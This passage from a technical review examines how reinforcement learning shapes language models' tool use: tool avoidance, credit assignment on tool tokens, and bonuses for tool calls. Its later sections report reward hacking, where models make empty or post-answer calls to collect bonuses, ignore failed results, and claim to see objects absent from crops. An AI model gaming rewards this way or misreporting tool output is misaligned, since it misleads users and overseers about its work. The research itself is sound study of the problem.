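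The equation explains why searching didn't decline, but not why it rose under PPO. The number of searches may have drifted upwards because the reward didn't penalise them. A person who kept getting blank pages would give up, but these models kept searching because useless searches never reduced their reward.

An answer-only reward does not penalise tool calls, even though a search may cost the operator money and make the user wait. A model trained this way can therefore learn to search more than it needs to. In *SAAS* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model reached about two searches per question in a first stage of training, then dropped below one when a second stage penalised needless searches. Its answers stayed about as good, apart from a mild, temporary dip.

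This makes tool avoidance harder to explain as just a way to save effort. If a model stops using its tool under an answer-only reward, the likely cause is that the tool was making its answers worse, at least at the time, or that one of the side effects of training described above removed the habit. Other training settings can also penalise calls, for example by counting a rollout that runs out of turns as a failure.

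### Is dropping the tool a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether tool avoidance needs fixing. Some argue that a model should stop using a tool that doesn't help. Hu and colleagues argue that the aim should be useful tool calls, however many there are. Their results partly support this, because after reinforcement learning, the model that had almost stopped using its tools was more accurate with them switched off.

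The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL, to answer questions about images. Both models could use a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image, and they were rewarded only for correct answers. Only Qwen3-VL had earlier training with this tool. At regular points during training, they tested each model on six sets of questions, both with and without the tool.

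Comparing the two tests question by question lets them split the effect of the tool into four parts. They count calls separately from what they call schema effects, which are changes in the answer when the tool's description is in the prompt but the model doesn't call it:

| Change when the tool becomes available | Model calls the tool | Model does not call it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer becomes right | Call gain | Schema gain |
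| A right answer becomes wrong | Call harm | Schema harm |

The two gains minus the two harms equal the difference in accuracy with and without the tool. Each part is also a product of three numbers. Call gain, for example, is

P(wrong without the tool) × P(call | wrong without it) × P(right | call, wrong without it)

Call gain can shrink because the model calls the tool less often or uses it badly. It can also shrink because the model has learned to answer more questions without the tool, which leaves fewer mistakes for the tool to correct.

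In both models, harm fell during training while gain stalled or shrank. Qwen2.5-VL mostly became less distracted by the tool's description, and Qwen3-VL made fewer calls that spoiled a right answer. Neither got much better at using the tool on questions it still couldn't answer alone. Ma and colleagues attribute at least 70% of the overall change in accuracy to the models getting better without the tool. They conclude that the models learned to keep the tool from hurting their accuracy but did not learn to use it well.

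Ma and colleagues also ran the same training without the tool. When both versions of Qwen2.5-VL were tested without the tool, the one trained without it scored 64.4% and the one trained with it scored 63.6%. The two versions of Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. So most of what the models learned didn't require this tool. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain this, since about 80% of the training data came from sources chosen to encourage tool use.

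The opposing view is that training compares the two success rates too early. A model that has had little practice with a tool uses it badly and so succeeds less often with it than without it. The model then calls the tool less and never gets the practice that might have made it worth using. The equation can't represent this because its list of rollouts is fixed from the start, so training can make a good rollout more common but can't add a better way of using the tool.

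*Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes such a "learning trap" in a model with visual tools. With no preparation except a prompt describing the tools, the model initially used them in about 20% of its responses, but this share fell to zero during reinforcement learning. The fall fits the lost-practice view, but it could also happen if the tools were of little use. Distinguishing these explanations requires teaching the model the missing skill and checking whether it then keeps using the tools.

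In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only for handling its tools well, such as zooming in on the right object or turning a rotated page upright. They then rewarded only the answer and its format. The model typically kept calling its tools, at increasing rates. When they used the second reward from the start, the model came to prefer reasoning in text.

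This is good evidence that a model may reject a useful tool because it lacks the skill to use it. It doesn't show that ordinary practice would have been enough, because the first stage also identified the correct regions and rotations for the model. The tasks also matter, since a rotation tool helps more when many documents are upside down.

A model that rarely uses a tool at first can still learn to use it. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that seldom searched early on, partly because it was poor at following the required format. With PPO, it slowly learned to search and reached an average exact match of 0.344, compared with 0.434 for a general-purpose model of the same size. With GRPO, its training collapsed and it ended at 0.100. Whether a model overcomes early tool avoidance therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the model's initial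 skill.

Ma and colleagues' own data partly support the critics. They looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong when the tool was available. The model hadn't called the tool in 271 of these cases. Two of the researchers reviewed a random 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool in 82.

Calling the tool would not necessarily have led to the right answer in those cases. In the other 99, the model called the tool and still failed. It cropped the wrong part of the image in 52 of them, and in another 37 it had the right part in view but answered incorrectly. With these weaknesses, many of the calls it skipped would have failed too. On these hard questions, the model seems both to avoid the tool and to use it poorly, which is roughly what the lost-practice view predicts.

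Testing a finished model with its tools on and off doesn't show how much the tool would have helped after more practice. To measure that, researchers would need to train matched models with and without protected practice, then compare their best accuracy on the same questions.

The choice of training questions also matters, because a model can sensibly learn to skip a tool on those questions and then face different ones in use. In search training, gaps in the database can make the problem worse by causing searches to fail where a guess from memory still succeeds. Zhao and colleagues found that the quality of the search environment affected final performance more than the method of assigning credit or the other training choices they compared.

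A habit learned on some questions can badly hurt accuracy on others, as an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues illustrates. They built a small model with two ways of responding, identified in its output as Alice and Bob. As Alice, the model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though it could still answer many of the same questions when they were labelled A.

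The researchers designed this model to fail, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. But it shows that a reward can select a habit that works on every training question and fails completely elsewhere. A model that stops searching because it remembers the answers to its training questions could fail in the same way on facts that are too recent for it to remember, and this would not show up in its training scores.

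## How failed attempts penalise useful tool calls

The tool-use equation treats each rollout as a unit and predicts only how often a model will use its tool. Training also changes how the model writes its calls. Suppose a model writes a program that returns the right number, then makes an algebra mistake and gives a wrong answer. Because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, GRPO makes both the program and the mistake less likely. If the same program comes before a correct answer in another rollout, that rollout's update makes the program more likely.

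*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) finds that training often penalises tool calls more than it rewards them, for three linked reasons. Wrong rollouts tend to spend more tokens per turn on tool calls. Training usually averages over tokens, which gives long wrong rollouts more weight. Failed calls also prompt retries, which make those rollouts even longer.

### Adding up the credit on tool tokens

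The study uses a version of GRPO for rollouts with several turns. A turn is a stretch of text that ends when the model calls a tool or answers. The group's mean and standard deviation count each rollout's score once per turn, so a four-turn rollout counts four times. The advantages therefore sum to zero over the group's turns, but not necessarily over its tool tokens, the tokens that make up the calls, including any code.

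In a hypothetical group of two rollouts, the correct one has 2 turns and 30 tool tokens, and the wrong one has 4 turns and 120 tool tokens. Each turn gets its rollout's score, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so the mean score over the six turns is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

| Rollout | Turns | Tool tokens | Advantage | Tool tokens × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 30 | +1.41 | +42 |
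| Wrong | 4 | 120 | −0.71 | −85 |
| Total | 6 | 150 | | −42 (after rounding) |

For any group with both right and wrong answers, the total credit on tool tokens is

C = (Mσ / N) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

where M is the number of turns, σ the standard deviation, N the number of tokens the model wrote, and m⁺ and m⁻ the average number of tool tokens per turn in correct and wrong rollouts. In the example, m⁺ is 15, m⁻ is 30 and Mσ is 2.83, which gives −42 before the division by N. Since M, σ and N are all positive, the total is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn. This can happen even if most of the rollouts are correct.

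Both rollouts in the example call the tool, so the tool-use equation predicts no change in how often the model calls it, but the calls still receive twice as much blame as credit.

The condition depends on how the software computes advantages. The public code for Search-R1 and ToRL counts each rollout's score once, however many turns the rollout has. The condition then depends on the number of tool tokens per rollout, and the total in the example would be −90.

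A negative total means the pressure on tool calls is mostly downward, but it doesn't guarantee that calls will become rarer or worse. Each advantage acts on one token in its own context, and making that token less likely makes the alternatives more likely.

### Why long rollouts count for more

Many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a rollout of 1,000 tokens gets five times the weight of one with 200. If the wrong rollout in the example has 1,000 tokens and the correct one has 200, dividing −42 by the total of 1,200 gives a tool credit of −0.035 per token.

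If the two rollouts are given equal weight, the credit for tool tokens becomes positive, even though the rollouts and advantages are the same as before. Tool tokens make up 15% of the correct rollout, which contributes 0.15 × 1.41 = +0.21, and 12% of the wrong one, which contributes 0.12 × −0.71 = −0.08. The average is +0.06.

The researchers made the same comparison on a real run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 500 steps on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Each step used one batch of 16 questions with eight rollouts per question. For every batch, they computed the total tool credit twice from the same rollouts and advantages:

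| Credit with equal weight per rollout | Credit with equal weight per token | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 368 (73.6%) |
| Positive | Positive | 91 (18.2%) |
| Negative | Negative | 36 (7.2%) |
| Negative | Positive | 5 (1.0%) |

Length weighting therefore turned positive credit negative in 73.6% of all 500 batches, or about 80% of those where credit would otherwise have been positive. Overall, it raised the share of batches with negative credit from 8.2% to 80.8%.

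These figures come from recalculating the credit in a single run. The study doesn't include a model trained with equal weight per rollout, so it is unclear whether changing the average would have improved the result. Dr. GRPO, a variant in the study that removes some length effects, raised a smaller model's average accuracy only from 28.6% to 29.0%. But it divides every rollout's loss by the same constant, so long rollouts still count for more.

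### Failed calls lead to more calls

At the end of the 500-step run, the researchers sorted test rollouts by whether the first program had run successfully. The model made another call in the next turn 89.4% of the time after a failure and 11.9% of the time after a success. The median text after the first call was 2,048 tokens long when the program had failed and 107 when it had succeeded.

All four models tested on mathematics also retried more often in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the retry rate was 60.6% in wrong rollouts and 36.0% in correct ones. Hard questions could cause both broken programs and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that retrying leads to mistakes.

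Retrying a failed tool call affects credit assignment because each retry adds tool tokens to a rollout that is more likely to be wrong. If the final answer is wrong, a retry that fixes the program gets the same negative advantage as the broken program before it. Training can therefore discourage the model from fixing errors as well as from making them.

### Calls get worse before they get rarer

In the 500-step run, the model did not stop using its tool. Its test accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200, then fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model that worked without tools. The averages before and after the peak show what changed:

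| Measure | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use rate | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, correct minus wrong | −24 | −122 |

The quality of the calls declined first. The share of working programs fell by almost a third, while the tool-use rate rose slightly.

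One likely reason is that a call is mostly code after a short opening marker, so most of the negative credit falls on the code. Broken programs also lead to further calls, and the study's prompt requires the model to run code at least once before answering.

The measurements fit a vicious circle, but they don't show what started it. The gap in tool tokens was already negative in the first 200 steps, when accuracy was still improving. Worse programs could also have widened the gap, since more failures mean more retries.

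### Three ways to correct the credit

The study's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), keeps the answer-only reward but makes three changes to training.

The first, Advantage Projection, averages the advantages of all the tool tokens for one question. If the average is negative, training raises each advantage by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the example, the average is −42 / 150 = −0.28, so each advantage rises by 0.28, from +1.41 to +1.70 in the correct rollout and from −0.71 to −0.42 in the wrong one. The gap between the two rollouts stays the same, so training still favours the calls that came before a correct answer.

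Decision Contrast acts on the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. It compares the average scores of the two kinds of rollout for the same question:

U = n / (n + η) · (R_tool − R_direct)

Here R_tool and R_direct are the average scores, n is the size of the smaller group, and η is a constant that shrinks the correction when n is small. Suppose six rollouts use the tool and three are correct, while two answer directly and both are wrong. If η is 2, U is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Training adds an amount proportional to U to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call, and subtracts it from the advantage of those that open a direct answer. If direct answers score better, the correction reverses.

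This is close to the comparison in the tool-use equation, with each rollout counting once regardless of length. It needs rollouts with and without tool calls, so it can't help once a model has stopped calling its tool altogether.

Supervised Replay stores tool calls from rollouts that ended in a correct answer, together with the text that led up to them. At each update, it trains the model to reproduce up to 32 of the stored calls, so the model keeps getting examples even when the latest batch contains few good calls.

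TACA improved average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for every model in the study:

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.6% | 46.0% |

It also helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model on other tasks. The average score on programming problems rose from 42.0 to 53.7, and the success rate in a simulated online shop rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

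The researchers then removed one part at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Average accuracy fell by 2.97 points without Advantage Projection, 2.66 without Decision Contrast and 3.03 without Supervised Replay. Any two of the parts therefore gained at most 2 points over multi-turn GRPO, while all three gained 4.6. The parts seem to work best together, but the study doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and the scores of the three reduced versions are too close to rank.

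These tests support the remedies more strongly than they support each proposed cause. For instance, TACA leaves the length weighting in place, so its success doesn't show how much harm that weighting does.

The study also contains a clear case of tool avoidance. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReTool, an earlier method for teaching models to use a code interpreter. Over the first 100 steps, the model used the interpreter in 1.5% of rollouts, compared with 75.8% under TACA. Accuracy on the training questions was almost the same, at 49.2% for ReTool and 48.1% for TACA, but on the test benchmarks ReTool averaged 28.6% and TACA averaged 33.2%.

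### Moving credit to useful searches in failed rollouts

Advantage Projection helps every call for a question equally. In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) try to identify which calls in a failed rollout should be penalised less. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images by searching with the image, searching the web with text and zooming in.

One question asks when the park in a photograph opened. In a successful rollout, the model searched with the image, identified Legoland Windsor and then looked up its opening year, 1996. In another rollout, the model could make the same image search but then look up the wrong park. GRPO would then penalise the image search too, although it was a good first step.

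TAPO looks for such matches among the rollouts for the same question. It groups similar calls from the successful rollouts, finds the group closest to each failed rollout's call, and changes that call's advantage to

min(A + β · s · c · A_match, 0)

where A is the failed rollout's advantage, s the similarity of the calls, c the share of successful rollouts that contain a matching call, and A_match the average advantage of those matches. The constant β sets how much credit to transfer. If A is −1, A_match is +1, s is 0.9, c is 0.75 and β is 0.8, the new advantage is −0.46. The upper limit of zero means that the call can lose its penalty but never earn a reward.

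At a moderate similarity threshold of about 0.5, more than half of the failed rollouts contained a call that matched one in a successful rollout. This share did not shrink as the model improved. Under plain GRPO, the number of calls per rollout declined during training, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the penalty on useful calls in failed rollouts.

With β at 0.25, TAPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 56.3% to 59.6%. Gains with two related training methods were also about 3 points. Finding the matches took less than a second per training step, because the program only compares the arguments of calls it has already recorded.

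Similarity between tool calls' arguments is only a rough guide to whether a call was useful. The program compares text searches by the words and letters they share, and zooms by how much the selected areas overlap. An image search takes no arguments, so all image searches for a question count as identical. If the model starts every rollout with one, that search will appear in all the successful rollouts whether or not it helped.

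In ablations, removing either safeguard lowered average accuracy. With β at 1.0, the full method averaged 59.7%. When Dong and colleagues no longer considered how many successful rollouts contained a match, the average fell to 55.0%, below plain GRPO. Credit based on one or two lucky matches was apparently worse than no correction. Removing the upper limit of zero lowered the average only to 59.1%, but the model's entropy grew uncontrollably during training.

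### Protecting calls that deserve blame

Some tool calls should become less likely, because a tool can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as Ma and colleagues found with image cropping. Advantage Projection doesn't check for this. When a question's tool tokens have a negative average advantage, it raises the advantage of all of them, including those in broken programs and misleading calls. It does the same for the marker that opens a call but not for the one that opens a direct answer, which works like a small bonus for using the tool. Decision Contrast can counteract this bonus, but only if the model answered the question directly in some rollouts.

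A more selective method is to test what each call changed. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, make an image model give a provisional answer just before it runs its code and another after it has considered the result. They use the two answers to decide how to assign the final answer's credit or blame:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Treatment of the call |
|---|---|---|
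| Wrong | Right | Gets credit |
| Right | Wrong | Gets blame |
| Right | Right | Gets no credit for the answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Gets no blame for the answer |

With this routing, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 70.0% when the final answer's advantage was applied to every token. Some bad calls still go unpenalised under the last row, because a careless crop on a hard question avoids the penalty as easily as a sensible one. In a rollout with several calls, the second answer comes after the last call, so the test can't distinguish good calls from bad ones.

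Supervised Replay carries the opposite risk of rewarding faulty calls. It selects calls by whether the final answer was correct, so it can store a broken program if the model later recovered from it. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, found that under ordinary GRPO the share of faulty calls in correct rollouts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another. They dealt with this by generating extra rollouts, keeping the correct ones with the fewest tool and format errors, and choosing among the wrong ones at random.

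Filtering out errors has a drawback if the model also needs to learn how to recover from them. *CLEANER* (2026) describes a method that replaces a failed program with the model's own corrected version before training, so the model learns from a rollout without the mistake. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) instead describes a method that turns failed calls into practice at recovery, with an error message to explain each failure. The first method presumably suits errors that a model can learn to avoid, and the second suits tools that will sometimes fail whatever the model does.

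These methods all adjust the credit for calls the model has already made. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, instead give the model another chance to make the call. They trained models that could run Python, search the web and zoom into images. On about 40% of the questions where at least one rollout used a tool, every tool-using rollout was wrong. The corresponding figure for rollouts without tools was about 25%. When every tool-using rollout fails, no call for that question can get a positive advantage.

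Part of that difference may come from group size, because only 20% to 35% of rollouts used a tool. If each rollout had an independent 50% chance of success, every rollout in a group of two would fail 25% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a group of six. Either way, the tool calls received no positive credit, but that doesn't prove that the tools were less reliable.

When all the tool-using rollouts fail, Kang and colleagues keep the reasoning before a call and have the model regenerate the call and everything after it. If a new attempt succeeds, its call gets positive credit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.8 points compared with GRPO. Adding 25% more rollouts in this way also scored 1.1 points higher than doubling the number of ordinary rollouts.

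## Rewards for making a tool call

Correcting how credit is assigned leaves the reward unchanged, so a tool call is still rewarded only when the final answer is right. Many groups instead change the reward, either by adding points for calling a tool or by withholding points from answers given without one. These rewards often stop tool use from disappearing, but a model can collect many of them by calling a tool and ignoring the result.

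### How the rewards are built

The simplest arrangement is to reward tool calls in a separate training stage. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a short stage that gives 0.5 for searching at least once, 0.5 for correct format, and nothing for the answer, so a correctly formatted response that includes a search gets full marks even if its answer is wrong. The second stage drops the search reward, scores the answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, and subtracts 2 points if the format is wrong. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" scores 0.67, which is twice the number of shared words (one) divided by the total number of words in the two answers (three).

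A stricter rule rewards a correct answer only if the model also used a tool. In *ASTER*, Zhang and colleagues call this rule ZeroForceTool and the answer-only reward Zero.

A milder option is a bonus on top of the usual reward. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model to zoom into images with the reward

R = R_answer + R_format + R_tool

where the model gets R_tool only if its answer is correct and it zoomed in at least once. Ma and colleagues, whose main experiments had no bonus, also tested a version that adds 0.1 under the same condition. Other groups pay a bonus only while tool use is low, or only for certain searches.

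### When a bonus is large enough

The tool-use equation also covers these rewards if the average reward replaces accuracy. Tool use rises on a question when rollouts with a call earn more on average than rollouts without one. With C as the accuracy with the tool, D as the accuracy without it and b as the bonus, the conditions are:

| Reward | Average with a call | Average without a call | Tool use rises when |
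|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | C | D | C > D |
| Bonus for any call | C + b | D | C + b > D |
| Bonus for correct answers with a call | C(1 + b) | D | C(1 + b) > D |
| Nothing unless correct with a call | C | 0 | C > 0 |
| First stage of R1-Searcher, format aside | 0.5 | 0 | Always |

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time with the tool and 35% without it, and the bonus is 0.1. If every call earns the bonus, the average reward for using the tool rises to 0.40, which is higher than the 0.35 for answering without it. If a call earns the bonus only when the answer is correct, the average rises to 0.33, so training still discourages calls. To make tool use the better choice, that bonus would have to exceed 0.35 / 0.30 − 1, or about 0.17, while a bonus for every call would only have to exceed 0.05.

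The gap can be much larger in practice. When the untrained model in *Pixel Reasoner* used its visual tools, 40.6% of rollouts hit an error in the tool call and 36.2% ended in a wrong answer, which left 23.2% correct. Without tools, the model was right 49.5% of the time. If those figures applied to a single question, a bonus for any tool call would need to exceed 0.26 to make using the tools more rewarding than answering without them. A bonus given only when the answer is also correct would need to exceed 1.13, more than the reward for the answer itself. The averages mix easy and hard questions, so the real thresholds vary, but a bonus of 0.1 could easily be too small.

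ZeroForceTool has no such threshold, because it never rewards a direct answer. But it gives the model little to learn from when calls are rare. If a model calls its tool in 2% of rollouts and is right in 30% of those, only 0.6% of rollouts receive a reward, and about 5% of groups of eight rollouts contain a rewarded one. With an answer-only reward and 35% accuracy without the tool, about 97% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers.

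The first stage of R1-Searcher always favours searching, but its effect on the second stage depends on how long the habit of searching lasts. In the idealised one-question model, with accuracies of 30% and 35%, a language model that starts the second stage searching 90% of the time would settle at 88.5%, while one that starts at 10% would settle at 8.7%. In real runs, the search rate often falls further than the idealised model predicts, so a high starting rate may only delay the decline.

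Song and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model answered 75.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, as judged by a model, compared with 50.6% for the best of the other methods they list. Those methods differ from theirs in many ways besides the search reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

### Small bonuses can have large effects

These thresholds compare average rewards, but GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. A small bonus can therefore become a large advantage when the rollouts' rewards are otherwise equal. Suppose all eight rollouts answer an easy question correctly and four of them use the tool. With a bonus of 0.1, those four score 1.1 and the others score 1.0. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages.

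On a question where about half the answers are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5, so a bonus of 0.1 changes the advantage by only about 0.2. Training therefore pushes hardest towards tool calls on questions the model already answers correctly, where it needs the tool least. Giving the bonus only for correct answers adds to this imbalance. A call on a question the model always gets right receives the full 0.1, while a call on one it gets right 20% of the time receives an average of 0.02.

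The experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this account. With the 0.1 bonus, Qwen2.5-VL called its crop tool much more often, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on questions it already got right. The calls corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. The tool's success rate on questions the model couldn't answer alone improved only modestly. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained with the tool.

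Neither kind of bonus rewards a second call, so both stop affecting training once every rollout in a group contains a call. A bonus for any call then adds the same amount to every score, which GRPO removes by subtracting the mean. A bonus given only for correct answers multiplies every correct score by the same factor, which GRPO removes by dividing by the standard deviation (ignoring any format score). From then on, training is the same as with an answer-only reward, except that a rollout without a call would lose the bonus.

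### Collecting the bonus with an empty call

A model doesn't have to choose between relying on the tool and answering directly. It can also make a call, ignore the result and answer from memory or from its own reasoning. If the result doesn't distract it, its accuracy is still D, but the reward treats the attempt as tool use. With the same figures as before, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Uses the result | Ignores the result | Makes no call |
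|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for any call | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a call | 0.33 | 0.385 | 0.35 |
| Nothing unless correct with a call | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |

The empty call earns the most under all three rewards for tool use. Raising the bonus makes calling more attractive, but it can't make the result more useful. The better choice between using the result and ignoring it still depends on whether C is greater than D, as it does with an answer-only reward.

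Tool use rose early in the ZeroForceTool run, but the calls often became trivial checks, apparently because one such check is enough to earn the full tool-call reward. A chain of ten useful calls earns no more unless it makes the answer more likely to be right.

Dong and colleagues trained a model to zoom, rotate and draw on images, and added a bonus like the one in DeepEyes. The model called its tools more often, but it often did so after writing its answer, when the calls could no longer help to produce it. Dong and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

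A bonus for calling a tool can teach a habit that helps on some kinds of questions and hurts on others. Compared with a reward for the answer alone, the bonus raised the score on rotated and flipped documents, where turning the page is likely to help, from 62.6 to 71.1. However, it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 84.3% on one part of a test with high-resolution photographs.

In *Pixel Reasoner*, one version of the model learned to collect the bonus with failed calls. Its demonstrations included no examples of recovering from a mistake. During reinforcement learning, it made more calls, and these increasingly returned errors, but it could still reach the right answer by reasoning in text.

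Two published examples of ignored errors involve a tool that selects frames from a video. In one, the call returns an error message and the model describes the frames as if it had seen them. In the other, the model notes that something went wrong but still describes the scene and picks an answer. Requiring calls to run successfully would rule out both cases, but it wouldn't stop a model from making a valid call and ignoring the result.

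### Do the extra calls help?

Zheng and colleagues tested the bonus directly, by training the same model without it, with a bonus for any call, and with a bonus only for correct answers. They also trained a version that reasoned only in text. The results on three tests of fine detail in large images were:

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
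| No bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for any call | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Bonus for correct answers with a call | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Trained to reason only in text | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With a bonus for any call, it kept making a minimal number of calls. When only correct answers earned the bonus, the number of calls gradually increased and accuracy was highest.

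On HR-Bench 4K, the version with a bonus for correct answers scored more than 20 points higher than the version without one. But the version without a bonus did worse than the model had before training. Giving up the tool can't explain this by itself, because the text-only version scored 75.4%. Something else probably went wrong in that run. The text-only version is a fairer comparison, and against it, zooming with the bonus made almost no difference on HR-Bench 4K but added nearly 12 points on HR-Bench 8K, where the images are largest.

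The simple threshold also doesn't explain why the bonus for correct answers led to more calls than the bonus for any call. A bonus for any call is easier to earn, and neither version rewards calls after the first. The increase may have come from further calls that improved accuracy, or the runs may have differed by chance. Zheng and colleagues don't state the size of the bonus, which makes the threshold explanation harder to check.

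A later audit, *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on what the calls achieve. It tested three published models that can zoom in on images (DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV). All three called the zoom tool on more than 94% of questions, but having it available raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points. With the tool, DeepEyes gained 1.4 points on HR-Bench 8K but did slightly worse on V*. Pixel Reasoner gained 2.6 points on V* and lost 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K.

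To test whether the models read the enlarged images, Zhao and colleagues replaced the first one with a random part of the picture that did not contain the object. DeepEyes still reported the object in 98.8% of cases, and Pixel Reasoner did so in 56.9%. Both models almost always recognised the object when it was there, but this means little for DeepEyes, which also reported it nearly every time it was absent.

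Zhao and colleagues also repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model during training. Its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% as it got better at answering from the whole image. Over the same period, it got worse at reporting what the tool had returned, and the share of irrelevant crops in which it claimed to see the object rose from 51.7% to 100%.

One would expect this result from a reward that includes a bonus for empty calls, but it doesn't prove that the bonus was the cause, because Zhao and colleagues did not vary the bonus in this test. They suspect the cause was the training questions, many of which the model could answer without zooming. The two explanations are compatible, because on an easy question the model can get the bonus by zooming and still answer correctly without using the result.

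### A bonus that stops when tool use is high enough

A permanent bonus keeps paying for calls long after the model has learned to make them. *Pixel Reasoner* describes a bonus that shrinks as tool use rises. For each question, the reward is

R = correct + α · max(H − rate, 0) · used − β · max(calls − N, 0)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, "rate" is the share of the group's rollouts that used a tool, and "used" is 1 if this rollout did. The target H is 0.3, α is 0.5, β is 0.05 and N is 1. The last term charges 0.05 for every call after the first.

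With eight rollouts per question, if one rollout uses a tool, it earns a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 1/8) = 0.0875. If two do, each earns 0.025. If three do, the rate exceeds the target and none of them earns a bonus. The charge also limits how many calls are worthwhile. A rollout that makes three calls is charged 0.10, so even with the largest possible bonus it has a net loss of 0.0125.

Tool use can settle below the target, because the bonus has to make up for any loss in accuracy. If the tool lowers accuracy by a constant 5 points, rollouts with and without it earn the same average reward when the model uses it in only about 10% of rollouts. Above that rate, the expected bonus is less than 0.05. If the tool lowers accuracy by more than 8.75 points, even the largest bonus is too small. GRPO's scaling complicates this calculation, since even a tiny bonus strongly pushes the model toward using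 the tool when all the answers in a group are wrong.

After learning from demonstrations, a model began reinforcement learning using its tools in about 55% of rollouts. Without a bonus for making tool calls, this rate fell to zero within 240 updates, so the demonstrations were not enough to sustain tool use. With the bonus, the rate fell for about 50 updates, stayed level for about 150 and then rose to around 80%. Average accuracy over four tests was 77.5% with the bonus and 75.0% without it.

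The bonus can't have directly caused much of the late rise, because when 80% of rollouts include a call, a group of eight almost never has as few as two that do. More likely, the bonus kept the model making calls until they were good enough to increase its reward without the bonus. The difference in average reward between rollouts with and without tools also narrowed during training. This supports the view that a model can abandon a tool before it has learned to use it well.

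The model that started with only a prompt describing the tools stopped using them, even though it apparently received the same bonus. Its calls were initially about 26 points less accurate than its direct answers, a gap far too large for the bonus to offset. A small bonus may therefore preserve a skill that a model has partly learned, but it can't be relied on to teach a new one.

The later audit still limits what one can conclude. The calls may have helped on the training questions, many of which required inspecting an image closely, but they added little on the two tests that Zhao and colleagues used.

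### Paying for searches that seem necessary

Another way to avoid rewarding pointless calls is to compare the rollouts in a group before assigning the reward. In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer difficult questions by searching the open web. A correct rollout that searched earns an extra 1.0, but only if no rollout in its group answered correctly without searching.

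This rule makes sense because it treats a search as necessary only when the model has failed without one, but it can still be wrong by chance. Suppose only one of eight rollouts skips the search, and it has a 50% chance of being right. Half the time it will fail, and the rule will wrongly treat the search as necessary if any searching rollout succeeds. When every rollout searches, there is no evidence about whether the search was needed, yet every correct rollout gets the extra reward.

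The extra reward should also have almost no effect under GRPO's scaling, except to make the answer count for more relative to the format score. It applies only when every correct rollout in the group has searched. Those rollouts then all score 2 instead of 1, while the wrong ones still score 0, and the scaling cancels the doubling.

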